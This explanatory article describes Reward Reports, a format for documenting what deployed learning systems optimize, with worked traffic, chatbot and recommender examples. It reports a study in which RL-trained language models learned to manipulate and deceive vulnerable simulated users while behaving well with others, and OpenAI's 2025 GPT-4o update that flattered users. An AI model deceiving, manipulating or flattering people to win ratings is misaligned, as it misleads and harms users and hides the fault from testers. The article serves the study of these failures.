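# Reward Reports: documenting what deployed learning systems optimize

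## Model cards, reinforcement learning and feedback

A Reward Report documents what a deployed machine-learning system optimizes, what feedback it learns from, and how and why these change. Its writers keep it up to date for as long as the system runs. Gilbert, Lambert and three colleagues proposed the format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), after four of the five had outlined it in a policy white paper that February. The proposal takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning (RL) and builds on two older kinds of documentation, the datasheet and the model card.

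### A conversation in RL terms

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for the results, and adjusts to raise its total score. One example is a dialogue agent, a chatbot built on a large language model. At each turn it receives an observation, which is the part of the conversation that fits in its context window, the text the model can process at once. Its action is the reply it generates. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action based on the observation. For a language model, the policy gives a probability for every possible reply to a given conversation. The user's response moves the conversation into a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward function computes this number from the state and the action. It may use clicks on a thumbs-up button, or a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

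Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over a stretch of time. If $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t r_t = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^H r_H$$

Here $H$ is the planning horizon, or how far ahead the optimization accounts for consequences. The discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 < \gamma \le 1$) sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

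Suppose a user asks about a plan that rests on a mistake. A reply that agrees with the user earns a reward of 1 now and nothing later, because the plan fails. A reply that points out the mistake earns 0 now and 1 on each of the next two turns, because the corrected plan works. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agreeable reply totals 1 and the correction totals 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so training favors the correction. With $\gamma=0.5$, the correction totals only 0.75, so training favors the agreeable reply. It also favors the agreeable reply at any discount if the horizon ends with the current turn. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so the designer's choice of horizon and discount determines which reply training favors.

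A longer horizon is not always better. The February white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a self-driving car. A car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may crawl along to save fuel for intersections miles ahead.

The analogy between chatbots and textbook RL is loose in places. RL theory usually assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state. A transcript does not strictly meet that condition, since what a person types next also depends on things outside the chat. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge this. They also call the context window the agent's "time horizon", which can confuse readers because a planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks, while the context window limits how far back it can read.

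Ordinary chatbot training is simpler than the formula suggests. In the standard method, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a reward model scores one complete response, with no next state and usually no discounting. Training therefore does not optimize for a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

### Prediction, and what retraining does to it

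Most machine learning in use is supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples to predict the label of a new one. A typical example is a program that sorts photographs into smiling and not smiling. In RL terms, its action is the label, its reward is accuracy, and its horizon is one step, so the sum above reduces to $r_0$. The program does not need to plan ahead, because the next photograph does not depend on how it labeled the last one.

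That independence often ends when the developer starts to retrain the model on data from its own use. For example, the company behind the dialogue agent might never run an RL algorithm. It might train the agent to imitate good replies, release it, and retrain it every month on the conversations that users rated highly. Each round is supervised learning, but the deployed version influences what users ask, which chats they finish and what they rate, so it shapes the training data for the next version. Over several months, the whole system acts, collects a score and adjusts, as an RL system does.

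In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues describe repeated retraining as reinforcement learning, drawing on research on performative prediction, which studies models that alter the population they make predictions about. The state is the current population of data, the action is the choice of new model parameters, the policy is the rule for updating them, and the reward is the new model's accuracy on the data that results from its release. On a video site, for example, a celebrity's face in a thumbnail may at first predict clicks very well. Once the site recommends videos on that basis, makers of poor videos add celebrity faces too, and the prediction becomes less accurate. Retraining can keep up in idealized settings, but Gilbert and colleagues warn that repeating a procedure designed for static problems can produce unwieldy dynamics. Nobody has chosen a horizon for the loop as a whole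 or, perhaps, even examined it as a whole.

The white paper put the limit for retraining large models at about once a day. In March 2026, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor described a much faster cycle, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, and can deploy an improved version every five hours.

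### Three kinds of feedback

With control feedback, the system reacts to what it observes while its policy stays fixed. For example, when a user who asked about pythons explains that she meant the snake, the model's next reply is about snakes, but its parameters have not changed. A thermostat that switches on the furnace when the room cools works the same way.

Behavior feedback changes the policy itself, through learning or retraining on usage data. If many users press thumbs-up on confident answers, the next version of the agent will sound more confident with everyone, including people who never pressed it. This kind of feedback makes responsibility hard to assign. The white paper raises the case of someone who starts watching violent extremist videos and then receives more and more of them because the recommender has learned from what they watched.

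In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this loop by training language models with RL on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics that earned good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in commercial products. It does show that average results may hide manipulation, since a test on typical users would have found a well-behaved model.

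Exogenous feedback occurs when the world outside the system's specification changes in response to its deployment. Dialogue agents have changed how people search the web and how they write, but the reward for a reply accounts for neither change. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert et al., 2022) gives a similar example, in which a news recommender optimizes for clicks and editors start to write clickbait headlines, although the designers had treated the supply of articles as fixed. Statisticians use the term distribution shift whenever new data stop resembling the training data. Exogenous feedback is narrower because the deployed system itself causes the shift.

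What counts as exogenous depends on the system's design. A developer could give a recommender a longer horizon and include video makers' satisfaction in its reward, which would make some of what used to be exogenous part of the optimization. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that anyone could include all of it, because the observations would have to be rich enough and the horizon long enough to cover politics and the economy. A narrower design leaves more out, so when an agent is rewarded for each reply separately, even the user's next message is exogenous.

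### Los Gatos

Navigation apps are an example outside chatbots. Los Gatos, California, lies on Highway 17, which carries traffic from the southern San Francisco Bay Area to the coast. On hot weekends, 10 to 14 days a year, more cars head for the beach than the highway can carry. Town of Los Gatos' *Study Session to Discuss Traffic Alleviation Measures* (2017), a staff report for the town council, describes one such Saturday in July 2017. Speeds dropped sharply as the flow approached 3,800 vehicles an hour, and the flow then fell toward 2,400. Mapping apps respond to the jam by suggesting local roads. As the larger local streets fill up, the apps send drivers to smaller and smaller ones, according to Town of Los Gatos' *Beach Traffic Questions and Answers* (last revised in 2023).

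A recommended route may be good for any one driver, but Gilbert and colleagues describe it as a shortcut that scales poorly, because it saves time only until too many people take it. They also point out that the same traffic model will recommend different routes depending on whether it optimizes arrival time or fuel use, so the objective matters as much as the accuracy of the predictions.

The rerouting is control feedback, and what happened to the town is exogenous feedback. Los Gatos closed a road at one end of town, and the traffic moved to residents at the other end. It tried making a downtown avenue one-way, and the apps pushed cars onto side roads and then back downtown, because every driver still needed the same on-ramps. It banned certain right turns on Saturdays, but only some apps took account of the ban. In 2017 the council told its staff to reclassify some streets from "residential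 collector" to "residential" and to notify the mapping companies, hoping to change an algorithm's output. By 2019 residents were complaining to a local television station, ABC7 News, that app traffic blocked a wildfire escape route.

The navigation app companies made some adjustments but declined to go further. The Town of Los Gatos attributed this to their business model, because an app that went further might lose drivers to a competitor that did not. The town also blames population growth and the limits of the highway, not only the apps. Someone who checked only whether the apps predicted travel times accurately would have missed the dispute.

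### Datasheets and model cards

Documentation for machine learning had until then concentrated on data and models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposed a similar sheet for datasets, with questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labeling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions cover, for example, who paid for the dataset, whether it is a representative sample of something larger, and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw. They are written to discourage yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill them in, because part of the purpose is to make the creators of a dataset think about it. A new version of the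 dataset should come with a new datasheet.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, describes a one- or two-page record of the model's details, intended use, relevant factors such as demographic groups or lighting conditions, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The central requirement is that developers break results down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good overall score can hide a bad one for some people. Both formats caught on. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each, and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face has adopted model cards.

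One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a smile detector, a neural network first trained to recognize faces and then fine-tuned to classify them as smiling or not. The card recommends it for light uses such as finding smiling photos in a collection, and warns against using it to infer emotion, since the labels reflect how a face looks rather than what the person feels. The training and test data come from separate portions of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs.

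The card lists four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong. With the decision threshold at 0.5, all four rates are between 0.04 and 0.14.

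The model's error rates vary by age and gender. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so predictions that an older man is smiling are wrong unusually often. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, which means the model misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues suggest further training on pictures of older men and caution against using the model on a diverse audience. The card also lists what the test could not cover, most importantly race and skin type, which CelebA does not record.

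A buyer could act on this information, but it describes one model and one test set at one moment. Mitchell and colleagues knew that models change, and they call for an updated card with every release. Their other card compares two versions of a classifier for toxic comments, the first of which did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Suppose a company builds the smile detector into a photo app that gathers smiling pictures into an album, and retrains it on the pictures that users keep. The detector's model card covers the training objective in half a line, as a standard loss function for two-way classification. It has no entry for why agreement with hired annotators is the right target for a family album, or what else the designers considered. Gilbert and colleagues criticize model cards in general for not recording why designers chose a learning method, what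 they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.

The card also does not cover the data that the app will produce. A smile that the detector misses never reaches the album, so no user can keep it, and the next training set will have too few of the faces on which the first version failed. The higher miss rate for men could therefore persist or grow without anyone choosing it. People may also learn that a broad grin gets them into the album and start posing for it, which would make family photographs less like the CelebA pictures behind the published error rates. A second card that repeated the CelebA test could report an improvement despite these problems.

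## The proposal of 2022 and 2023, worked through a traffic example

In April 2022, two months after the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues published a preprint with the full template and three example reports. They presented a shorter version that year at a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. A revised paper in 2023 added a fourth example, on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The template kept the same six parts throughout.

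The workshop version opens with the example of Facebook, which changed its news feed to favor "meaningful social interactions" and got more negative and divisive content. The company was adjusting hundreds of parameters several times a day. According to a former employee, the system had become so complex that data scientists could not trace the bad effects to the change. Gilbert and colleagues want a Reward Report to make that kind of tracing possible.

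### A freeway exit in Oakland

The example that best shows how the template works is a hypothetical deployment at a freeway exit in California. Project Flow is a real research simulator for traffic that includes self-driving cars, but the freeway installation, its meetings and the complaints about it are fictional. The example can therefore show how the format is supposed to work, but it is not evidence that the format works in practice.

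The first part of the template, system details, covers who runs the system, when the current reward function applies, whom to contact and where to read more. In the example, the Project Flow team built the controller and the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) operates it. The team trained the controller in simulation during 2020, using 2019 traffic data, and a road trial began on January 1, 2021.

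The designers use the second part, optimization intent, to explain what the system is for, how far ahead it plans, and why they chose a learning system over a fixed model or hand-written rules. This controller is meant to reduce stop-and-go waves near the exit from State Route 24 to Telegraph Avenue. It sends lane and acceleration advice to connected self-driving cars, whose steady driving smooths the flow of human-driven traffic around them. The designers chose RL because the causes of these waves, such as roadworks and debris, are hard to model in advance. They also hoped to relieve residential streets of the traffic that navigation apps send there, and cited Los Gatos as a precedent.

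### What the controller earns

Optimization intent also includes the performance metrics, which are the quantities in the reward plus any others that the designers use to tune the system. The controller's reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t)=\lVert v_{\text{des}}\rVert-\lVert v_{\text{des}}-v(t)\rVert-\alpha\sum_i\max[h_{\max}-h_i(t),\,0]$$

Here $v(t)$ is the speed of traffic across the whole system, and $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed, 25 meters per second (about 55 mph). The headway $h_i(t)$ is the gap, in seconds, between self-driving car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. The designers set $h_{\max}$ to 1 second and the weight $\alpha$ to 0.1.

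The first term, a constant 25, discourages crashes because a collision ends the simulation early and the controller loses the reward for the remaining steps. The next term subtracts a point for every meter per second by which traffic misses the desired speed, and the sum subtracts a small amount for each car that follows too closely.

Suppose traffic moves at 20 meters per second and three self-driving cars have headways of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5 seconds. The speed term subtracts 5 points. Two cars fall short of the one-second headway, by 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, which subtracts another 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The reward is 25 − 5 − 0.07 = 19.93.

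The headway penalty is tiny. Even a car with no gap at all would reduce the reward by only 0.1 points, as much as traffic that runs 0.1 meters per second too slowly. The plain-language description lists avoiding collisions, consistent speed and steady following distance, which sound like three goals of similar weight. Caltrans shares both the description and the parameters with Oakland and Berkeley, so an engineer at either city could notice the imbalance.

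The reward has no term for diesel vehicles or nearby streets. If the controller discouraged slow trucks from using the exit and this raised the average speed to 21 meters per second, the reward would rise to 20.93 no matter where the trucks went instead. Yet the designers' statement of purpose includes the hope of relieving residential streets. A reader can find this mismatch by comparing two fields of the same document, which is a good argument for putting them side by side.

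Oversight metrics are quantities that someone monitors but the designers leave out of the reward. They serve as a check because the system has not learned to improve them directly. The example lists the number of vehicles leaving the controlled stretch per hour, the number per meter of road, their average speed, the average and longest time a vehicle spends there, and the length of simulated runs. Designers are also supposed to explain why each metric is monitored but left out of the reward, but the example indicates only whether higher or lower values are better. Every metric describes the controlled road or its simulation, so none could have revealed a truck on a side street.

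### Institutions, engineering and upkeep

The institutional interface covers whose job the system takes over, whose interests it affects, whether it explains its decisions and how people can contest them. The controller does much the same job as the signals that regulate traffic on freeway ramps. It also gives Caltrans more surveillance of the road through the cars' sensors. The stakeholder section lists road users whom the controller may serve badly, including buses, groups of motorcycles, cyclists, homeless pedestrians, and heavy vehicles that accelerate in unusual ways. Oakland and Berkeley can review and contest the system's performance every six weeks, under an agreement that does not include neighboring Emeryville.

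The implementation part gives the engineering details. For each self-driving car, the controller observes the car's speed and lane, and the speed and headway of the vehicles directly in front and behind. It recommends accelerations, which the cars do not always follow exactly. Its policy is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The operators retrain it every six weeks, so the system has behavior feedback as well as control feedback.

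The observations don't identify a vehicle's engine or weight, so the controller could treat diesel vehicles differently only because of how they move. Lambert and colleagues use the term "pruning information" for the risk that arises when designers simplify an environment to suit their method. This can change what the reward means for the agent and shift risk onto systems outside it.

For evaluation, the designers describe their tests, how far the tests predict behavior in use, and what standard the system has to meet. The Project Flow team first tried the controller on a simulated ring road 1,400 meters long, half of it under the controller's influence. Performance dropped only slightly when they moved the controller to a simulated open road. The simulated human drivers follow a standard formula that sets their acceleration from their own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle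 in front. Its parameters match typical traffic in the area. Success in a second simulation is weak evidence of how the controller would perform on a real freeway, especially with atypical vehicles.

The last part, system maintenance, covers how often the writers will revisit the report, which events ("update triggers") should make them do so sooner, and what has changed so far. In the example, the most important triggers are collisions and near misses. Others include a security breach, a new kind of vehicle at the exit, a new local law, a large change of staff at either city's public works department, and behavior that contradicts an earlier version of the report. A "significant" shift in an oversight metric can also count, with the threshold left for Caltrans and the cities to agree on, but complaints from residents are not listed.

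### From v0.1 to v0.6

The changelog records changes, their dates, and the reasons for them. Version 0.1, from October 8, 2020, covers a system that existed only in simulation. Version 0.2 marks the start of the trial on January 1, 2021, and sets the six-week schedule for meetings and retraining.

By v0.3, on February 14, the controller was earning less reward on the road than the simulation had predicted. The designers and Caltrans engineers considered changing their assumptions about human drivers or lengthening the planning horizon, which here is a stretch of road. They found that the assumptions fit the 2019 data and concluded that the 500-meter horizon had left too little room for stop-and-go waves to develop. They extended it to 800 meters and retrained the controller, and the gap between simulation and road appeared to close. This is the changelog at its most useful, because a reader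 can learn what went wrong, which remedy the team rejected and why, and whether the other one worked.

In v0.4, on April 1, Caltrans told the cities that the controller was slowing diesel vehicles near the exit, a problem the example calls "behavior throttling". The officials decided to add diesel throughput and congestion to the oversight metrics. They did not change the reward or the training environment because they had seen no increase in accidents or driver complaints.

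Version 0.5 records the regular meeting on May 15, where officials noted a significant decline in diesel traffic at the exit. They made no other substantial changes.

The public works departments called an emergency meeting on June 12, which produced v0.6. Residents were complaining about diesel vehicles on residential streets around Emeryville, where noise had increased a lot and air pollution slightly. Caltrans officials reviewed the changelog and found that the controller had been causing diesel vehicles to avoid the exit. The agencies set up a Diesel Vehicle Taskforce to recommend changes by the second regular meeting from then, roughly 12 weeks later.

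The v0.4 entry let officials trace the cause. Without it, they would have had little reason to connect noise in Emeryville with software on a freeway, and might have blamed roadworks or a navigation app. The metrics they added in v0.4 then provided the supporting evidence in v0.5.

The same entry shows that officials had known about the throttling for ten weeks before the emergency meeting, and recording it did not prevent the harm. They had looked for problems among drivers, but the harm fell on people who lived nearby. Because they wrote down their reason for doing nothing, a critic can at least find the mistake in it. Version 0.6 still only proposes two possible fixes, either a local ordinance to limit diesel vehicles on residential streets or a new training environment that teaches the controller to handle them properly.

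The v0.5 entry also breaks its writers' own rules. An update prompted by a significant shift in an oversight metric is supposed to include the size of the shift and the officials' best explanation of it, but the entry has neither. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) describes a similar weakness in American environmental impact statements. Agencies assessed the effects of projects piecemeal, and the statements ended up justifying those effects instead of holding anyone accountable for them. If nobody had complained, the v0.4 entry could have been used to justify the traffic system's effects in the same way.

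### Errors in the example

The traffic example gives inconsistent figures for the length of a simulated run. It lists a duration of 3,600 seconds, steps of 0.2 seconds, and a total of 1,800 steps, but 3,600 seconds would take 18,000 steps of that length. Another passage confirms the step length. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward loses half its weight after about 700 steps, which the example correctly converts to slightly over two minutes. Either the number of steps is wrong or the run lasts six minutes instead of an hour, so a reader can't determine the planning horizon.

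The date of the diesel problem is also inconsistent. The section on failure modes places its first appearance in v0.3, but the changelog places it in v0.4, more than six weeks later. That difference would matter in a real dispute over how long officials had known about the problem. The diesel metrics that officials decided to add in v0.4 are also missing from the list of oversight metrics in v0.6, so someone who read only the list would not know about them.

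These mistakes are harmless in an invented case, but researchers presenting a model of good documentation missed them. A real report would need a reviewer who didn't write it and an archive of old versions. Only v0.6 of the example has been published, so readers can't tell whether its warning about heavy vehicles came before or after the complaints.

### Why not a better model card?

In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues compare three kinds of documents:

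| Document | What it describes | When people write it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Afterward | Recommended use, core metrics, known ethical issues |
| Datasheet | A dataset | Afterward | Motivation, composition, collection, uses |
| Reward Report | An optimization problem | Before and after deployment | Assumptions about the domain, horizon, parts of the specification |

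A Reward Report describes the task that the designers set for the neural network, whereas a model card for the traffic controller would describe the network and its test results. The designers start writing the report before they know the results, so they can record what they expect and later versions can show where they were wrong. The v0.3 entry notes disappointing performance, which nobody could have noticed without an earlier prediction to compare it with.

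The model card's breakdown of results by group would have been useful here. If the Project Flow team had tested the controller separately on diesel vehicles, they might have found the throttling before the trial began. The Reward Report template mentions differences between groups only as an example of a possible oversight metric.

The white paper gives three reasons for going beyond model cards. One is that designers need a regular changelog so they can revisit the specification when a system exploits it in unexpected ways, and keep a record of the features and rewards they rejected. This reason is the easiest of the three to challenge, because the model card already has fields for how a version differs from earlier ones and why the developers chose their metrics. Mitchell and colleagues also describe their list of sections as incomplete and open to tailoring, so a developer could add fields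 for rejected designs, oversight metrics and update triggers.

Developers revise their model cards. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compared successive versions of language models on Hugging Face. The cards changed in 71% of comparisons between major versions and 80% of those between minor versions. The weight files changed less often, in 67% and 48% of comparisons respectively. These figures show that versioned cards exist, but not that the revisions explain anything or respond to what happened when the models were used.

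Another reason is that people harmed by a system need "design receipts", which would let them connect the harm to a particular choice and, if necessary, go to court. A card with the right extra fields could also contain those receipts. But a card and a Reward Report would both depend on the developer's willingness to write down something embarrassing. Mitchell and colleagues admit that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty.

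The remaining reason is the most convincing. A model card describes a component, such as a face detector, that other engineers can put to many uses. According to Gilbert and colleagues, an RL system is too closely tied to its surroundings to be documented that way, so each deployment needs its own document. If Caltrans installed the same controller at another exit, the model card could stay the same, but the Reward Report would have to cover different neighbors, agencies and oversight metrics. Someone other than the model's developers would probably have to write it, because the developers may never hear about complaints in Emeryville.

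The traffic controller gets new weights every six weeks. A new card for each release would have matched the regular meetings but not the emergency meeting in June, which followed a change in the neighborhood rather than a release and produced the most important entry in the changelog.

A developer could avoid all of these problems by writing a card for each deployment, starting it before launch, and updating it whenever something happened outside the model. That card would in effect be a Reward Report, so the objection is right that the work does not require a new kind of document. But the template adds a standard set of questions, which makes it harder to leave out the awkward ones without anyone noticing.

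Model cards are harder to apply to systems made of several models. Mehta and colleagues argue that separate cards for every classifier in a chatbot like BlenderBot 3 would not explain its failures, because the performance of each part depends on the others and on feedback from users. But they concede that Reward Reports fall short in tracking performance on key metrics over time. They would like continuous snapshots of the whole system, as detailed as the one-time snapshot a model card gives of a single model, with user feedback sorted by standard measures.

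The template allows for such figures, since it refers designers to model cards and datasheets when they document their tests. In the traffic example, a count of diesel vehicles per hour in every version would have quantified the decline that v0.5 describes only in words.

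## Reports on real systems, and what companies disclosed by 2026

Gilbert and colleagues could invent an answer for every field in the traffic example. Their other three examples cover a real chatbot, film recommender and game-playing program, so they had to find the answers in papers, blog posts and code that the developers had released. The gaps in their answers to the template's 26 fields show how much an outsider can learn about a system's rewards.

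### BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a research chatbot that would improve by talking to the public. It combined a 175-billion-parameter language model with internet search and a long-term memory of earlier messages. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message. A thumbs-down opened a list of complaints: spam, off-topic, rude, nonsensical or other. Meta then used a classifier to try to separate sincere users from people who wanted to corrupt the bot, so that it could train later versions on the sincere feedback.

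The best part of the report is its discussion of how weak this feedback is. Users liked about 4% of the large version's messages and flagged 1.15% as off-topic. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that people react only to very good or very bad replies, in which case the bot may be much worse than its ratings suggest. The list of complaints also has no option for a reply that is accurate and polite but off-putting.

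Meta asked paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same conversations. They agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of the users' dislikes, but often disagreed with users about what was wrong with a reply. With a smaller version of the bot, crowdworkers were more likely than users to call a bad reply off-topic and less likely to call it rude. A bot could therefore learn different things depending on which group's labels it was trained on.

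The report has much less on the reward. One entry describes it as minimizing safety risk but gives no formula. It also gives no weight for the thumbs votes, which another entry lists as a performance metric. The fields for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model, what would prompt retraining, or how it would weigh users' feedback against the paid labels from the original training. As of January 2023, Meta had not updated the bot, so the changelog instead contains advice to the designers and a description of a different Meta model.

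Outsiders wrote the report with help from Meta's team, and some entries include phrases such as "to my knowledge". Its main value is in the questions it leaves open that only Meta could have answered, such as which outputs would make the company take the bot offline.

### MovieLens and MuZero

MovieLens is a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. They publish their methods and data, and the report on it has an answer in every field except performance standards. It even gives the exact score $S$ by which the site orders films for each user:

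$$S = 0.9\,R + 0.1\,P$$

Here $R$ is the film's rank by the rating the model predicts the user will give, and $P$ is its rank by the number of ratings it received in the past 10 days. Both ranks run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

Suppose one film has a rank of 0.8 for predicted rating and 1.0 for popularity, and another has 0.9 and 0. The popular film scores 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 and the other scores 0.81, so the popular film comes first. Before version 4.0 of the site, in November 2014, only the predicted rating counted, so the other film would have come first. The researchers added popularity because they had evidence that it made users more satisfied.

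The popularity term could also create a feedback loop. When a film moves up the page, more people see it, some of them rate it, and those ratings raise its popularity score for the next 10 days. Gilbert and colleagues attribute changes in taste mainly to outside causes, but concede that the site's data are too coarse to detect the site's own influence. For example, the site records when a user rated a film but not when the user watched it. The entry stating that nobody has observed reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

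The changelog has 13 entries, from August 1997 to March 2015, reconstructed from a published history of the project. The entry for version 4.0 covers the new interface, a choice of recommendation models and several other changes, but omits the addition of popularity to the score, which appears only in the fields on metrics. Some of the reasons for changes are also outside the changelog. For example, the site stopped making new users rate 15 films before it recommended any because this took them 6.8 minutes on average and 12.6% never finished, but that explanation is under engineering tricks. A reconstruction also can't recover what the designers expected from a change unless they wrote it down at the time.

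MuZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. Its reward is easy to describe because it depends on winning or on the game's score, but six of the 26 fields in its Reward Report have no real content. Recourse, performance standards and the changelog are marked "N/A", engineering tricks is marked "Not documented", and limitations and evaluation validity are blank. Under data flow, the report states only that DeepMind has documented it poorly and uses Google's infrastructure.

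Some of these gaps are harmless, because players don't need a way to appeal the program's moves. The missing changelog is harder to excuse, because the report is supposed to trace the system's development from DeepMind's earlier programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and its other fields describe major changes, such as the decision to stop training on human games. The oversight metrics include whether human opponents improved after playing the program, which can't be determined from its win rate. Fan Hui, a professional Go player, credited his games against AlphaGo with raising his world ranking from about 600 to 300 in three months.

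Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between Reward Reports and other documentation, but only their invented traffic example shows one in use. None of the three real examples has an entry written while the system was changing.

### What became of the project

The team hoped that volunteers would write more reports and collect them on GitHub. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a page in an online course, Lambert wrote that many of the most influential RL systems belong to private companies that face little regulation, "so the burden of documentation falls on the public." He wanted the changelog to combine the designers' changes with problems that users noticed. The public can report those problems, but the BlenderBot and MuZero reports show how little it can find out about the designers' changes.

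Web searches find no Reward Report that a developer has published on its own system. In January 2026 the website of Gilbert and colleagues still advertised for interns and linked to the paper, the white paper and the GitHub repository, but it didn't list any later reports. The team page still placed Lambert at Hugging Face and described a job he was due to start in the summer of 2021 as upcoming. According to ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*, he was training models at the Allen Institute by January 2026.

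Lambert has continued to write about the problem in his newsletter, Interconnects, but his requests have become more modest. In May 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec for ChatGPT and its other products. *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* welcomed it as one of the most useful disclosures a company could realistically make. Contracts with data suppliers restrict what companies can release about the human preferences they train on. Releasing reward models would add risk and work, and would benefit only the few researchers able to study them. With a specification, the public can at least tell whether odd behavior is a bug or intended.

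### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, an OpenAI product failed in a way that Reward Reports were designed to document. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Lecture 9* of a course on language-model training, Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

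In a short explanation published the next day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including ones for whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

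The weights matter because they can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If votes make up 20% of the reward, the honest reply wins by 0.70 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60. The two replies tie when votes make up one third. OpenAI's two posts give no real figures, so outsiders know which signal the company added but not how strong it was.

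In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict votes and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. He had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up in a chat window. The BlenderBot report had raised a similar doubt about the same kind of button more than two years earlier.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk of it, but no test before launch measured it. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over its testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

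The A/B test was also weak because its measures included thumbs votes, which were now part of the reward. A model that had learned to win votes by flattery would therefore tend to do well on the test. In the template's terms, votes had become a performance metric, but OpenAI was still using them as an oversight metric.

Several fields of a Reward Report would have covered the update:

| Field | What an entry could have recorded | What OpenAI disclosed afterward |
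|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Votes added to the reward, and why | The addition, with a general reason |
| Reward details | The weight of each signal and how staff chose it | Only that the primary signal had less influence |
| Oversight metrics | A measure of sycophancy, or the lack of one | The lack of one |
| Evaluation validity | The testers' doubts and the limits of the A/B test | Both, in general terms |
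| Changelog | The date, the reason and the expected effect | The date and a partial explanation |

The changelog would also have cleared up a discrepancy between the two posts. OpenAI described thumbs votes in the first post as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and in the second as an additional reward signal in this update. Both could be true, for instance if the company had previously used votes only to select training examples, but a reader can't tell from the posts.

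Recording all this would probably not have stopped the release. The people who approved it already knew about the testers' doubts, and recording those doubts on a form would not have changed how much weight they gave them. The oversight field was the most likely to make a difference, because its writers would have had to name something that OpenAI monitored but did not reward, and they might have noticed that nothing on the list measured flattery. Even then, somebody would have needed the authority to delay the launch.

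OpenAI's promises dealt with that authority more directly than a Reward Report would. The company promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer users an optional trial phase, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. In the first post, it said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That amounts to a longer planning horizon, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction or how much weight it would give it.

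### What companies disclose now

Anthropic's rough counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is a constitution, a document it uses to shape the personality and values of its Claude models. Lambert thinks every leading developer should publish a specification like OpenAI's. He would rather read a specification than a model's standing instructions, because engineers adjust those instructions until the model passes their tests, while a specification describes roughly what the tests are for. Anyone could compare GPT-4o's flattery with OpenAI's stated policy and conclude that the model was not behaving as intended.

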